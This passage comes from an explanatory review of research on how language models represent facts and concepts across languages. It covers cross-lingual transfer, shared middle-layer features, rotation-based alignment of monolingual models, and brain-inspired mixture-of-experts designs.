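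Across many training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. The researchers calculated the score from facts that appeared in both languages in the training data and measured accuracy on facts that the model had seen in only one, so the score is not simply another measure of that accuracy.

Blum and colleagues trained two models on the same facts, 8% of which were parallel for one model and 30% for the other. The 8% model went through an early phase in which states from the same language were similar even when they concerned different facts. Only the 30% model reached full accuracy across languages. Training for ten times as long did not improve transfer.

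A single model can unify some facts and not others. One model transferred every year correctly but not every city, possibly because there were 100 cities but only 20 birth years and 30 death years. Each year therefore appeared more often, so chance differences in how often it appeared in the two languages were proportionally smaller. This made the language a weaker clue to the year than to the city.

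### What pushes languages apart

That explanation relies on the first of two properties that Blum and colleagues propose as causes. *Informativeness* is how much knowing the language helps predict the answer (formally, the mutual information between the two). Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model that has not yet learned where a person was born can improve its guess by using the language of the text. *Extractability* is how easily the model can recognise the language. A single letter can identify Greek, but Spanish and Italian are harder to tell apart because they share many letters and words.

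To change informativeness alone, the researchers added new people to the training data. Here is how this works for one city, with invented numbers:

| Training data | Births in Bern, language 0 | Births in Bern, language 1 | Share in language 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Balanced | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Imbalanced | 80 | 40 | 67% |

The balanced and imbalanced versions of the data add the same 20 people, each in only one language, so the amount of data and the number of parallel facts stay equal. Transfer between languages was consistently worst with the imbalanced data, and balancing improved it even when the training data contained no parallel facts. This suggests a new explanation for why translated text helps multilingual models. Each translated fact shows that two sentences mean the same thing, but it also adds the same answer to both languages, which makes the language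 less useful for predicting the answer.

To vary extractability, or how easily the model can identify the language, the researchers changed the tokenizer. When tokens are whole words, any word of a template reveals the language, but when they are single characters, the model has to combine several first. Because changing the tokenizer has other effects, they also trained character models on data with one language in capitals and the other in lower case, which makes the language easy to recognise again. Transfer was best when both languages were in lower case, at every share of parallel facts.

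Blum and colleagues also looked for the effect in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The more vocabulary a language shared with English, the more consistently a model answered factual questions in the two languages, with an average correlation of 0.69. Languages that share vocabulary with English usually share its alphabet and often its ancestry, so this correlation is weaker evidence of causation than the results from the small models. But when Japanese or Chinese replaced English in the comparison, shared vocabulary explained less than 1% of the variation in consistency.

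The small models have an easier task than a model that links *citron* to 柠檬, because names, cities and years are the same tokens in both languages and only the relation, such as "was born in", has two forms. Transfer still often failed, which is more striking than its successes. The invented languages have no grammar, so the experiments do not show whether a unified representation would leave grammar out.

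The researchers manipulated the data and observed how unification and transfer changed, so they have good evidence that informativeness and extractability affect both. But their evidence that unification itself causes transfer is correlational. One could test for causation by pushing the two languages' states together during training, without changing the data, and checking whether facts then transfer.

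### Taking English away

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the share of English in training data drawn from real languages. They trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. One further model was trained only on the other four, in equal amounts. They built the tokenizers from evenly balanced text so that differences between models would not simply reflect how they split words.

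The researchers trained transcoders, which approximate a model's MLPs with sparse features, and scored each feature with the entropy measure that Tang and colleagues had used for neurons, rescaled so that a feature equally active in all five languages scores 1. In every mixture, features were most multilingual in the middle layers and more language-specific near the beginning and end. The model without English had the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6.

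The model was trained without any English and had no other dominant language, so the result is good evidence against the idea that languages share a middle region only because the model converts them all into its main language.

The results are consistent with a weaker version of the English-pivot claim, in which a dominant language pulls the shared region towards itself. As the share of English in the training data grew, the overlap between its features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped with one another by 89%, but if they were connected only through English, they should probably share at least as much with English as with each other. Harrasse and colleagues describe English as a convergence point, which fits the logit lens results for Llama 2 and the Japanese-trained models better than a literal translation step does. Training a model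 on 90% Arabic would test more directly whether any dominant language has this effect.

Harrasse and colleagues also call the shared region an architectural property. That claim is too strong, because Blum and colleagues obtained either unified or separate representations from the same architecture by changing the data. Depth matters too, since four-layer models trained on children's stories had similar entropy in every layer.

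High entropy is also weak evidence of what a feature represents. A feature that marks the end of a sentence, like those Bogdanov and Huang found in solutions to maths problems, would be active in every language. Attribution graphs for particular prompts are more informative. When a model had to complete a sentence about the four seasons, groups of middle-layer features contributed to the answer in several languages. Circuits for determiners such as *the* stayed largely language-specific. Similarly, function words rarely passed through English in some of the models that Schut and colleagues studied.

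### Late features that set the language

If the middle layers are shared across languages, later layers have to select French or Arabic words. Harrasse and colleagues found a small group of features in the last layers, each active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in its language. These features get information about the language from early features and from the input tokens.

The researchers set one language's late features to zero and added another language's, using activations from a translated prompt. This moved the correct word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking. Making it the top prediction usually required changing more features or trying several strengths, so this small group of features accounts for much of the output language, but not all of it.

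The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others, just as English had few language-specific neurons in Llama 2. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English is the default output, so the model needs fewer of these features to select it. This would also explain why the models in Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments leaned towards English before switching to another language.

Shared middle layers did not make the models equally good in every language. To find out why some languages were weaker, the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and found that features in the late layers changed most. Arabic had an additional problem: the tokenizer often split its words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to put back together. A model can therefore have a shared concept and still fail to recognise or produce the Arabic word for it.

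### Models that know only one language

A multilingual model has to fit all its languages into one set of parameters, which favors shared representations. Monolingual models are under no such pressure. *Goldfish* is a family of small monolingual models for 350 languages, each with its own training text, vocabulary and parameters. The 2026 workshop paper *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, from the machine-learning conference ICLR, used these models to test whether similar concepts develop without that pressure.

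The Goldfish models in the study have the same architecture and training budget, which therefore cannot explain differences between languages but could explain similarities, since two networks with the same design may arrange any input in similar ways. The researchers therefore measured how similar the models were on sentences with the same meaning, and found that the similarity exceeded a baseline for architecture. They then copied activations from one language's model directly into another's, without training anything to convert them. According to the study, this pushed the second model's predictions towards the copied meaning, most strongly in early and middle layers.

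It would be surprising if direct copying worked well, because separately trained models have no reason to use the same coordinates. Suppose an English and a German model each represent countries in two dimensions:

| | English model | German model |
|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Japan | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The two models arrange the countries in equivalent ways, but the English model's state for France means Japan in the German model. Swapping the coordinates first would fix this.

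Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested both kinds of copying in the Goldfish models. They first measured similarity with *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which makes a table for each model of how similar every sentence's state is to every other sentence's state, then compares the two models' tables. Rotating all of a model's states leaves its table unchanged, so CKA can detect a common arrangement even if the coordinates differ.

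Across 36 pairs of languages, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78 for true translations and 0.17 when each sentence was paired with the translation of a different one. The mismatched pairs control for architecture because they use the same two models and the same sentences, and differ only in the pairing. Five larger models from different developers, for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, gave 0.71 and 0.18, so the similarity does not depend on a common design. The similarity increased with the amount of training text and was greater between languages with similar syntax.

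Translations have more than their meaning in common. They also tend to match in length, and they often contain the same numbers and names, which mismatching disrupts as well. Patching a specific fact is a better test of content. Zhou and colleagues used parallel sentences to find the best rotation from one model's states to another's, and then applied it to prompts about capital cities. For example, they took the English model's state for France from "The capital of France is", rotated it, and put it in place of another country in a German prompt. The patch counted as a success if it made the German model's probability for Paris rise. The table gives results for patches into French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models:

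| State inserted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The target model's own state for the new country | 76–98% |
| English state, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random state with similar statistics | About 50% |
| English state, not rotated | Clearly below 50% |

The rotation was learned without data from this task, so it must preserve some information about which country a state represents. The success rates are less impressive than they sound, though. Zhou and colleagues write that patches flip the prediction, but they count a patch as successful if it raises the new answer's probability, even if the old answer remains more likely. They also chose each patch's starting layer partly because the rotated states did well there.

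The last row conflicts with the workshop study. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an unrotated state is a coherent signal in the wrong coordinates, like the English France that means Japan in the example. Their matching test supports this. They took states from one model's last layer and looked for the nearest state in the other model. Averaged over all 36 language pairs, this found the correct translation 88.7% of the time with the rotation and 0.2% without it. The two studies may have used different prompts and measures, so direct copying could work in some cases. But there is stronger evidence that these models arrange concepts similarly in different coordinates.

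Languages can therefore develop similar representations without joint training. Some of the similarity must come from the texts, which describe the same world and have similar statistical structure. But a common arrangement is not enough for facts to transfer. A fact that the English model learns stays in that model unless someone supplies the rotation. The same could be true inside one multilingual model. The languages in Blum and colleagues' poorly transferring models might have equivalent arrangements in different coordinates. The unification score would still be low because it compares states without rotating them.

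### Building the separation in

Researchers can also design a model to separate language from other abilities. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving each layer four alternative versions, called *experts*. A small network called a *router* sends each token to one of the four, and the choice can differ from layer to layer. The experts correspond to four brain networks and are meant to handle language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world.

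They started from ordinary pretrained models with up to 3 billion parameters and copied every layer four times, so the experts were identical at first. Training then had three stages:

1. Train the experts on 3,055 examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to one of the four domains, and only the expert for that domain processed its tokens in full.
2. Freeze the experts and train the router on the same examples, without forcing its choices.
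3. Train the whole model on 939,000 general examples with no domain labels.

The specialisation largely survived the third stage. The router sent arithmetic to the logic expert and stories about people to the social expert, and it relied on the language expert mainly in the early layers, which nobody had told it to do. The researchers then removed one expert at a time:

| Expert removed | Effect |
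|---|---|
| Logic | Large drops on two maths benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K |
| Social | Slight gains on both |
| Language | A significant drop on every benchmark |

On two broader benchmarks, MMLU and BBH, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others drew on several.

These results show that the logic expert matters for maths and the social expert does not. They do not show a double dissociation between language and logic, because removing the language expert also harmed maths. This is expected if early layers use the language expert to read the problem, and the localizer studies had the same difficulty when they switched off language units in ordinary models. The main benchmarks also test reasoning and knowledge rather than grammar, so they cannot show whether removing the logic expert harms grammar.

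The model is useful for checking localizers because its builders know what each part is for. The localizer for the multiple demand network, which compares hard sums with easy ones, picked out the logic expert. The theory-of-mind localizer was less successful at finding the social expert, though it improved in the larger model. The language localizer, which compares sentences with non-words, favoured the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. This supports the objection that this comparison selects units for subject matter as well as units for language.

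AlKhamissi and colleagues also trained two comparison models on the same data, one with experts but no brain-inspired curriculum and one without experts. The specialised model performed at least as well as both, so building in the separation doesn't necessarily reduce performance.

None of this shows that ordinary models are organised in the same way. AlKhamissi told EPFL that the team picked four well-studied brain regions and trained a module for each. The team chose the number of modules and the boundaries between them, and labelled the text that gave each module its role. With labels for law, sport, cooking and music, the same procedure might well have produced experts in those subjects. Evidence about ordinary models has to come from models whose parts nobody assigned roles in advance, such as those in which Han and colleagues found separate neurons for grammar and reasoning.

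Many ordinary models also have experts, but these are not specialized in the way brain networks are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labeled experts in ERNIE 4.5 by what activates them. The labels include fragments of chemical names, keywords in configuration files and punctuation in code. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Command A+, which uses eight of its 128 experts at a time, and found that most of the apparent modularity disappeared under causal tests. This does not contradict Han and colleagues' results, because neurons for grammar could be scattered across many experts.

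How modular the experts become depends on training. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near full performance* describes EMO, a model trained so that small groups of its experts can work alone. EMO scored 12.0 on GSM8K with all 128 experts and 12.2 with a suitable subset of 16. A standard mixture-of-experts model fell to 4.9 with only half its experts, so its limited ability to solve these problems must have been spread across far more of the network.
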